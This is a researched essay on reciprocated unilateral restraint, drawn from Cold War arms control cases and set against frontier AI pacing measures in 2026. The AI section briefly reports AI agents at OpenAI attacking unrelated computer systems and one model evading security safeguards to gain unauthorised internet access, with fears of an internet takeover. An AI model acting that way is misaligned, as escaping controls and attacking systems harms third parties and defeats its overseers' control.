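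These players had little to lose, and they faced no real risk of an opportunist because the experimenters had programmed the partner to turn cooperative. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) restored that risk by testing a two-round game of Kydd's in which each player is either benign or hostile and doesn't know the other's type. Benign players prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting the other player, while hostile players prefer exploitation. The first round is a trial for the second, and the experimenters can vary its stakes.

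Hostile players also cooperate when the first round is worth very little, so that they can cheat when the stakes rise, and benign players are afraid to cooperate when it is worth too much. Kydd proved that if players are fully rational, there is always a range between these extremes where only benign players cooperate. This holds however little they trust each other at the start, though lower trust requires a smaller first step.

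As Kydd predicted, benign players in the experiment identified each other best at intermediate stakes. But the effect was much smaller than in his theory, and many benign pairs still ended up competing. Low initial trust also did lasting damage, contrary to his model. The result is evidence against the view that states can never learn each other's intentions, but it also suggests that a well-chosen first step between deeply suspicious rivals will often fail.

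It also exposes a weakness in Osgood's advice. Small, easily reversed steps protect the first mover, but an opportunist can also take them at little risk. Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), describes Osgood's answer as steps small and reversible enough to be safe, yet large and indisputable enough to show a real change. That is the right standard, but a government cannot reliably know beforehand whether a step will meet it.

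### Kennedy's experiment

The best-known trial outside the laboratory began on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In a speech at American University, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days later, and within ten days of the speech negotiators had agreed on a hotline between Washington and Moscow. A treaty banning atmospheric tests followed that summer. Bunn also lists reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, in troops in central Europe and in the production of nuclear material for weapons.

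The sociologist Amitai Etzioni studied these months in "The Kennedy Experiment" and concluded that such initiatives could work. In his account, the process stalled that autumn because of its own success. Moscow had begun to offer steps of its own, and Washington had to match them or spoil the new mood. The resistance he describes came from the first mover's own side. West Germany objected more and more bitterly, an election year was approaching, and the administration wanted no further accommodation.

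Critics have questioned most parts of this reading. Etzioni may have ended his account too early, since Bunn points out that he missed further initiatives under President Johnson. The concessions were also small. Clinton St. Quarterly, which favoured the method, acknowledged that neither side gave up anything that would close off its future options, and the treaty left both free to keep testing underground.

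It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bidgood found it listed in Kennedy's papers, in one case as a gift, though that is weak evidence that he read it. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. If Kennedy arrived at the method by himself, his steps can still be a fair test of it, but nobody designed them as one, and fear from the missile crisis could explain much of the result.

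Horowitz noted that the Soviet Union had been the first to urge a test ban. Similarly, Gorbachev had long wanted much of what Bush offered. So in the two cases advocates cite most often, the first mover surprised its rival with something the rival already wanted. That makes the rival's reply easier to explain, but it also means the method is less well tested on steps a rival has never sought.

### Weakness, propaganda and secrets

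A common objection is that a hostile rival will see restraint as weakness and press harder. Horowitz made a version of this argument in the 1960s, saying that reassurance would not end the Cold War if it came from conflicting national interests rather than mutual fear. Osgood's reply was to keep the means to retaliate and to stop expanding the steps if the rival didn't respond. Schelling replied that rivals with conflicting interests can still have some in common.

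Neither reply covers a rival that cooperates at first in order to cheat later. Bidgood cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, who observes that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who behaved well on small matters will do so on large ones, where it has more to gain by cheating. A first mover can reduce this danger by never taking a step that relies wholly on goodwill earned from the last one, but that also limits how far the process can go.

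A rival may also dismiss the step as propaganda, as governments often have. For example, Washington did not match the nuclear test moratorium that Gorbachev declared in 1985. Bidgood and Revill advise telling the rival privately before the public announcement, as Bush did with his letter and call to Gorbachev. Advance notice is hard to reconcile with Osgood's wish for surprise, though a few hours may satisfy both. Bidgood and Revill also recommend steps that require a real sacrifice and are hard to reverse, taken when both sides are at similar stages of modernising their forces. A state that has just finished building new weapons gives up much less by accepting a freeze than one that is about to start.

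Inspection poses a different problem once the rival has decided to match. States could end most worries about cheating by opening their territory to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that they rarely do so because monitoring must reveal enough to expose a violation but not so much that it helps the other side attack or outbuild the state it is inspecting, and for many weapons no level of access meets both requirements.

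They distinguish open deals, in which a state admits inspectors or volunteers data, from closed deals, in which each side relies on its own intelligence. Paired unilateral pledges are normally closed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a closed deal holds if the reward for compliance, weighted by the chance that cheating comes to light, is at least as large as the temptation to cheat. Leaving out their discount for future payoffs, the condition is:

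[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival's intelligence detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer for compliance, G is what the cheater gains from being armed compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The model assumes that success is visible at once. If, to use invented values, λ is 10 percent, G is 20, k is 1 and S is 2, then the temptation is 1, and the deal holds only if intelligence would detect at least 44 percent of unfinished efforts.

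The history they examine mostly fits. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Broader limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because they might have revealed its military weaknesses. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s partly because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Outsiders took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, but it no longer had any.

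The model also helps explain how the PNIs worked when nobody could count the warheads. Poor intelligence is tolerable when cheating gains little, and a few hundred hidden artillery shells would not have changed the balance between two states with thousands of strategic warheads each. For weapons that could change the balance, Coe and Vaynman's argument is in tension with Schelling's. A limit of zero is the easiest to understand, but it needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because the first few weapons above zero matter more than the first few above a hundred.

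Demonstrative verification partly avoids the dilemma because the first mover chooses what to show. For example, it can destroy a launcher in the open and keep the rest of the base closed. This can prove that it destroyed that launcher, but not that it has no others elsewhere.

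## What happened when governments tried this at other times?

Before and after 1991, other governments announced restraint and waited for a rival to follow, but few rivals responded as fully or as quickly as Gorbachev did. Washington and Moscow tried this with nuclear testing three times and got a different result each time.

### The test pause of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests, while the Americans were about to begin one in the Pacific, and the US government treated the announcement as a trick. The Soviets resumed testing that autumn. By then President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva, and Britain had made a similar offer. All three countries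 hurried to finish their tests first, and all testing stopped after two last Soviet explosions in early November.

The pause in nuclear testing rested on separate statements, which soon began to differ. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to test again, though it would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Then, on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a weapon two days later. More than fifty tests followed in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons.

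A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have been working on it during the pause. The United States had prepared much less. It began small underground tests in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. Each side could easily detect the other's atmospheric explosions, but the pause did not cover preparations, and these gave the Soviet Union a head start of several months.

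American officials remembered this for a long time. Jack Matlock, who advised Reagan on Soviet affairs, wrote in memoirs cited by Bidgood and Revill that many in the Reagan administration were determined "never to be taken in again".

### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

In June 1985, three months after taking office, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan proposing that both countries stop testing nuclear weapons. On 28 July he told Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop on its own from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States also refrained. He renewed the moratorium four times and kept to it until February 1987. During that time the United States carried out more than 20 tests.

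The two countries were at different points in their weapons programmes. Reagan had begun a large build-up in 1981, with a revived bomber, a new land-based missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines. Soviet modernisation had slowed, and Moscow started only one new strategic missile programme that decade. Some American officials thought the Soviets had tested unusually often just before the halt. Reagan told reporters that they had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would stop the United States from catching up.

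Officials in Washington also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. They may have been partly right, since a Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit discusses how limits on testing could reduce American advantages in fields such as directed-energy weapons.

Gorbachev's way of announcing the halt made matters worse. His letter reached Washington one day before he went on Soviet television, and Matlock thought Moscow usually did this when it expected no agreement. The White House used the day to prepare a rival offer, inviting Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada, and published it just before Gorbachev spoke. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction. In a commentary for Bidgood and Revill's study, Tong Zhao blames both governments for rushing to claim credit.

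But Bush gave Gorbachev even less notice in 1991, only hours, so the amount of notice can't explain why one offer failed and the other succeeded. Bush did telephone to explain his plans, and he and Gorbachev already knew each other well, whereas in 1985 most of Reagan's advisers knew almost nothing about Gorbachev.

Verification was not the main obstacle either, although American officials often complained about it. On 5 December 1985 Gorbachev wrote that if Washington joined the halt, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating. Time reported that the administration suddenly began to listen, although the offer was vague. Two weeks later the White House said the United States would need to test for as long as it and its allies relied on nuclear weapons to deter aggression (Reagan Library, 1985). It called a complete ban a long-term aim, to follow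 deep arms cuts, better verification and a better balance of conventional forces. When Gorbachev extended the halt again in August 1986, a State Department spokesman said that a moratorium was "not in our security interests" (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*).

Gorbachev also threatened to resume testing. In March 1986, he warned that the Soviet Union would test again if the United States did so after the end of the month, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects Soviet Talks on Test Ban* reported. The United States tested in April, but he extended the moratorium in May anyway. This showed that his threat was empty, but he was also giving up more by not testing, which made his restraint harder to dismiss as a pose. The political scientist Alan Collins argues that this persistence began to reduce Western distrust. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman argue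 more narrowly that it improved the Soviet image among the American public, American allies and a few officials. Gorbachev made other conciliatory moves in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the moratorium.

Moscow had asked for an end to testing but eventually got better measurement of tests that continued. In March 1986 the White House again invited Soviet experts to Nevada, this time to examine an American system for measuring explosions (Reagan Library, 1986). Reagan was prepared to move towards ratifying two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions, if the two sides could agree on verification. Experts from both countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987. In 1988 the two sides visited each other's test sites and carried out a joint experiment in measuring explosions. Both treaties took effect in December 1990,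 almost four years after the moratorium had ended.

### The halt that lasted

In his reply to Bush in October 1991, Gorbachev declared another one-year halt to nuclear testing. The Bush administration declined to match it. Frank von Hippel, a physicist whose account Bidgood and Revill follow, writes that the Soviet halt and Yeltsin's later extension of it prompted members of both parties in Congress to introduce a bill to suspend American tests. Bush signed the suspension into law on 2 October 1992, a year after his officials had rejected a halt in Moscow. A country that moves first can therefore fail to persuade a rival government and still have its restraint matched, if someone else in the rival country has the power to require it.

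The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992. The last Soviet test was in 1990, and Russia has not tested since. Both countries can maintain their warheads with computer simulations and experiments that produce no nuclear explosion, which makes the halt easier to keep than it would have been in 1985. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never taken effect. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but said it would not test unless the United States did.

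American policy on nuclear testing has become less certain. On 29 October 2025, President Donald Trump threatened to "start testing our nuclear weapons on an equal basis" (Kimball 2025, *A Model for Effective Nuclear Risk Reduction*). The United States was still observing the halt when Bidgood and Revill published their study in 2026.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. The Pentagon would propose how to dispose of the existing stocks. Nixon also backed a British draft treaty banning the weapons. He did not make any of this depend on the Soviet Union, and there is no sign that he discussed it with Moscow beforehand.

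Nixon had several reasons. The United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and critics at home and abroad tended to treat chemical and biological weapons as one subject. About 5,000 scientists had signed a petition demanding a review of American policy. Open-air tests of nerve agent and the dumping of chemical weapons at sea had also caused scandals. In May 1969 Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered a review by several agencies.

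Field tests had made the Army fairly confident that a large biological attack would work, but the President's Science Advisory Committee found the weapons slow to act, unreliable, unpredictable and difficult to store, with little use on the battlefield and limited value as a deterrent. The United States already had nuclear weapons for that purpose. Biological weapons were also cheap to produce, and the CIA had warned in 1964 that many less developed countries could acquire some biological or chemical capability. Nixon was therefore giving up weapons that were of little use to the United States but could have been dangerous in the hands of poorer states. He kept the chemical arsenal, which his advisers valued more.

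Moscow took more than a year to reply diplomatically. It had insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. In August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that it might accept a separate ban on biological weapons, and by the end of March 1971 it had submitted its own draft. The superpowers then took over the negotiation and presented identical texts in August 1971. They had weakened the British proposal, partly because both cared more about their nuclear arms talks. States signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which does not provide for inspections, in April 1972, nearly two and a half years after Nixon's speech.

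Meanwhile, the United States tried to show that it was keeping its word. From 1971 it destroyed its stocks and converted the facilities to other uses, with wide press coverage. It published more about its research, and the Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit one of the converted sites. This early example of demonstrative verification doesn't seem to have convinced the people who mattered most. Sergei Rogov, a Russian specialist on the United States, later told Western scholars that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever Washington did. Some Russian scholars still maintain that the American weapons research continued.

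The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own weapons programme. From about 1973 it carried out much of the new work through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work to Western intelligence. Yeltsin publicly acknowledged the programme in 1992.

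The Soviet reply was false on the point that mattered, and outsiders took almost two decades to establish this. The deception did not make Nixon's decision a mistake, because he based it on the weapons' low value to the United States and not on Soviet behaviour. It would have been much more serious if he had given up weapons the country depended on. The lack of a treaty alone does not explain the failure, because the Soviet Union was a party to one.

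### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies straight from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to a satellite and destroys it by collision. In November 2021 Russia used one to destroy one of its own old satellites. The collision produced at least 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and astronauts on the International Space Station had to take shelter (Foye and Rosa Hernández, 2022, *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*). The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of such missiles and urged other countries to make the same pledge.

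The United States gave up little by making the pledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that Washington had not said since the Cold War that it intended to field a purpose-built anti-satellite weapon, and that the pledge's wording allowed tests against simulated targets. The pledge also does not prevent the United States from developing anti-satellite missiles or using them in a war. American missile-defence interceptors can already reach satellites, and one destroyed a failing American satellite in 2008. Satellites are easier to hit than incoming warheads because they follow predictable paths. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that Washington would almost certainly not have made the pledge if it had doubted its ability to disrupt a rival's satellites in wartime.

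The United States also had much to gain from the moratorium, because its forces rely heavily on satellites and debris from a test can hit any country's satellites. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a Chinese test in 2007 created more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris, and over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later. The Pentagon strongly supported the moratorium.

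Other states can check this pledge more easily than any of the promises made in 1991. A destructive test leaves a cloud of debris that several countries can track, and it is obvious who fired the missile. *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (Arms Control Today, 2022) quotes State Department messages that called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties." If checking had been the main obstacle, China and Russia should have found this pledge unusually easy to accept.

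American allies and partners joined the US pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests, beginning with Canada in May 2022 and New Zealand in July. Japan and Germany followed in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to Arms Control Today's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). All 27 members of the European Union later made the commitment, as European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems* reported. By January 2025, 37 countries had followed the United States, though most of them could not have carried out such a test anyway. Only the United States, China, India and Russia have ever destroyed a satellite this way, and the last three have not made the pledge.

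Washington also took the idea to the United Nations. The General Assembly resolution *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022) called on all states to make the commitment. It passed on 7 December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it, along with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. India abstained. Voting for the resolution committed a government to very little, and SpaceNews reported six months later that supporters were still trying to persuade more countries to make the pledge itself.

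The eight states that opposed the resolution in committee noted that the United States already had the capability it was asking others not to test. In the committee's debate, recorded by the United Nations (2022), Cuba objected that the commitment had no legal force and applied only to tests that create debris. Sri Lanka, which abstained, complained that the text did not cover research, production or use. India wanted a negotiated, verifiable treaty covering all threats in space. Russia, explaining its vote against a related British text the same day, accused Western states of promoting rules that suited themselves.

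In 2004 Russia promised not to be the first to place weapons in space and invited other countries to do the same. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Multilateral Space Security Initiatives* (2023), 37 countries had made that promise by October 2025, almost the same number as had made the American pledge. The United States and most of its allies voted against the Russian resolution in the same committee session in 2022. Neither country had much reason to join the other's pledge, because Russia was offering to forgo weapons in orbit, where it feared American missile defences, and the United States was offering to forgo a kind of test that it no longer needed.

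This problem has since grown. In January 2025 Trump ordered work on a missile shield, later named Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in orbit. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026) says that others would see these as possible anti-satellite weapons, and that the plan could undermine talks on responsible behaviour in space. The 2022 pledge does not cover the interceptors, because they would be fired at their targets from orbit rather than from Earth. Project Ploughshares' *Ready for lift-off?* had already warned that the pledge would spread more slowly if other countries thought it barely constrained the United States, and suggested adding limits on space-based interceptors. Even so, some governments want to strengthen the pledge, and in 2025 Italy proposed considering a legally binding version.

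### Russia's missile offers

Russia promised not to be the first to deploy intermediate-range missiles in February 2019, the day after the United States announced that it was leaving the 1987 treaty banning them. The United States was leaving because it believed that Russia had already fielded a banned missile, the 9M729, so the promise was worth little to it. Russian officials had displayed the missile's equipment that January, but most NATO governments ignored the event.

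Putin wrote to the leaders of several dozen states about the offer in September 2019. In October 2020 he said that Russia had not deployed certain ground-launched cruise missiles in its European regions, and offered mutual inspections. The United States showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022. Meanwhile, it was developing and testing its own missiles in this class and temporarily sending some abroad. Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025.

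Dmitry Stefanovich, a contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, argues that the moratorium still slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat, because Russia did not deploy such missiles on any meaningful scale before mid-2025. His judgement depends on accepting Russia's account of the 9M729. He acknowledges that Russia may have lacked the industrial capacity to build many of these missiles, in which case the moratorium restrained very little.

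Moscow's offer in September 2025 to keep to New START's limits for another year had a warmer reception at first. Kimball notes that Trump called it "a good idea", but the United States did not formally accept. In March 2026, a month after the treaty expired, Stefanovich thought both countries were informally staying within the limits.

### Two attempts to reuse the 1991 format

In November 2001 President George W. Bush told Putin that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. He was willing to put the promise in writing but did not ask for a treaty. Putin promised comparable cuts but wanted a binding agreement. The United States was about to leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and planned to keep many of the withdrawn warheads in storage, so Russia had reason to worry that the Americans might reverse the cuts.

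The result was the Moscow Treaty of May 2002, which is about two pages long. It has no inspections of its own and does not define which warheads count. Its limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. Putin got the treaty he wanted, but it contained little more detail than a pair of speeches would have. In 1991, Washington had been the side that wanted a quick agreement on strategic missiles.

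In Berlin in June 2013, Barack Obama said that the United States could safely cut its deployed strategic warheads by up to a third, and that he would seek negotiated cuts with Russia. Some arms control specialists had urged him to make parallel cuts without a treaty, but Republicans in Congress opposed this. Russia replied that any further cuts must take account of missile defences, long-range conventional weapons and other nuclear powers. The proposal had produced no results by the time Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Because Obama did not make the cuts first, Russia could stop them by declining to negotiate.

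### The cases compared

The table includes the 1991 exchange for comparison. "Private notice" means notice to the rival before the public announcement.

| Case | Cost to the first mover | Rival's weapons programme | Private notice | Response | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Low at first: a test series had just ended | About to begin a major test series | None known | Rejected at first; three-way pause from November | Nearly three years |
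| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Active, and later expanded in secret | None known | Support for a treaty, then secret violation | Still in force |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Disputed; rose with each extension | In the middle of a build-up | One day | Refused, with an offer to measure tests instead | About 18 months |
| Tactical nuclear cuts, 1991 | Low for ground-launched weapons, higher for naval ones | Modernisation largely complete | Hours | Largely matched within eight days | Partly in force |
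| Soviet test halt, 1991 | Low: an undeclared pause was already under way | Modernisation largely complete | About an hour | Refused by Bush, matched by Congress a year later | Still observed in 2026 |
| American strategic cuts, 2001 | Low: many warheads went into storage | Ageing and shrinking | Yes, at a summit | Matched, with a request for a treaty | Six months, then a treaty |
| American offer of strategic cuts, 2013 | None unless Russia agreed | Modernising | Unclear | Declined | Never began |
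| Russian missile moratorium, 2019 | Disputed | Starting to develop the same class | None known | Largely ignored | Six and a half years |
| American anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Low | China and Russia both developing such weapons | Unclear | Joined by 37 states, but by neither rival | In force since April 2022 |
| Russian offer on New START limits, 2025 | Low for a single year | Modernising | None known | No formal acceptance; informally observed in March 2026 | Since February 2026 |

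### When do rivals match?

Bidgood and Revill compared Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium, the 1991 exchange and Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. They found that one-sided steps seem more likely to work once weapons development or production has levelled off. In 1985 the United States was in the middle of a build-up and would have had to interrupt it to reciprocate. By 1991 both sides had largely finished modernising their strategic forces, and the Gulf War had just shown how much the United States could do with conventional weapons.

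The other cases in the table mostly fit this pattern. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, when each had just rushed through a series of tests. Russia matched the American cuts in 2001 when its own arsenal was shrinking for lack of money. Rivals with active programmes did not match the missile moratorium or the anti-satellite pledge. The biological weapons case fits poorly, since the Soviet Union accepted a ban and then expanded its programme.

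A simpler explanation for the same pattern is that governments match restraint when they lose little by it. A programme that has levelled off is one common reason, but there are others. In 1991 Moscow wanted its warheads back from the republics and would probably have gained from matching even if it had been building new ones. Bidgood and Revill say it is unclear how much the state of weapons development influenced the 1991 exchange, so their finding depends largely on the contrast with 1985.

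Trust also changed between those two years, and they think the change mattered. They conclude that a rival will read a one-sided step correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists. Yet they also find that governments turn to such steps when they distrust each other too much to negotiate. If both findings are right, the distrust that leads governments to try one-sided steps also makes those steps less likely to work.

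The study also found that replies often come late or in a form the first mover didn't want. Gorbachev's first moratorium led to better measurement of tests, and Nixon's announcement led to a treaty that he privately dismissed. A step can also be useful without leading to anything more. Rabia Akhtar, a contributor to the study, says that India's and Pakistan's test moratoria have gained time and made relations a little more predictable, though they have not led to a negotiated agreement.

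The study covers only three cases and presents its findings as hypotheses, not general conclusions. It also lists domestic politics, the manner of the announcement and the leaders' personalities as possible causes, so there are more possible causes than cases. Between 1985 and 1991, nearly all of these changed together in ways that made it easier for a rival to match the other side's restraint. The later cases add some support for the finding about weapons programmes, but relations were also poor in most of the cases where the rival refused.

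## What restraint of this kind has been offered in frontier AI?

By the first week of December 2026, two American AI companies had slowed some of their own work, and one of them had promised to keep doing so. There was no public sign that a rival had matched either slowdown, and neither the US nor the Chinese government had promised one. Most other announcements that year were proposals for rules that everyone would follow later.

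### The September declarations

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and Amodei feared that it could move too fast for people to control the results. He was also alarmed that a large group of AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults might be able to take over the internet.

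Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so they could check its safety promises and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies. Amodei addressed his request mainly to lawmakers, whereas Bush had addressed his directly to his rival in 1991. Amodei also said that pacing did not mean halting model training.

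Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reported that leaders of other large AI companies quickly added their support. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) described their statements as new commitments, but much of what followed was less definite. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared national and international standards, common measurements and an incident-reporting system. The first goal it listed for OpenAI itself was still to build an automated AI researcher, while finding ways to keep people involved in AI self-improvement.

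OpenAI did pause the training and testing of its most capable models that month, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company later said that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI was reacting to its own accident, and there is no sign that it asked anyone else to stop.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord is closer to a signed political agreement than to a set of paired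 pledges, and Basu describes no requirement that companies slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November, Amodei announced a measure closer to the 1991 initiatives. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment (reliably doing what their developers intend), so it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would spend part of the delay protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

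Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable.

Amodei did not make the delay depend on what rivals did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards a law he wants the United States to pass. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. It would also set a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, and let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk.

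He also expects voluntary steps to spread through what he calls a "race to the top". When one of Anthropic's safety practices attracts a recruit, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This seems plausible for practices that are easy to adopt and please staff. It is less obvious that a company would give up weeks of progress for the same reason.

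Outsiders have trouble telling a deliberate delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) presents the key passage on the forum LessWrong. One reader there asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power for the later stages of training. Another replied that an employee would expose such a deception.

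Charts that Anthropic published four days later make this a fair question. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report, points out that the charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model is markedly more capable than anything Anthropic has released. If Anthropic had just finished pretraining that model, it gave up less by waiting before the next run than Amodei's announcement suggests. American officials had similar suspicions about the Soviet test halt in 1985.

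Anthropic's embedded evaluators could help to settle such questions. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said that it planned to embed evaluators from several organisations to monitor, among other things, how it divides its computing power between different kinds of work. An early example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had a high level of access. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. The public therefore cannot check METR's conclusions.

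### How much time do six weeks buy?

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, responded the next day with an estimate of the effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's model gives a median delay in dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low.

The main reason is probably that Anthropic is delaying one training run, not its research. Its staff and existing models can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than one started in November. On these figures, each week of delay postpones dangerous capabilities by at most half a day.

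The waiting period attracted less attention but could matter more. Lifland estimates that keeping to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI increasingly drives its own progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

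A short delay can still be worthwhile. Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment before training a stronger model, and six weeks of work to protect the weights might achieve that even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. But the estimate weakens the delay as an offer to rivals, because a competitor that matched it would also slow down very little.

### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's objections

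Later on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control, and that every frontier company should be willing to say the same.

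OpenAI's proposal does not yet bind anyone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had outlined a version on 22 November that needed less agreement. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), each company could adopt the common limits on its own and promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. If several companies did so, this would be coordinated unilateral restraint in the full sense.

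Pachocki's metric was pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. People often report the loss as perplexity, which is its exponential. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

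Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not register what a model gains after pretraining from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and the training process rewards success. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists some of the figures for OpenAI's models, alongside their scores on a general index of capability:

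| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

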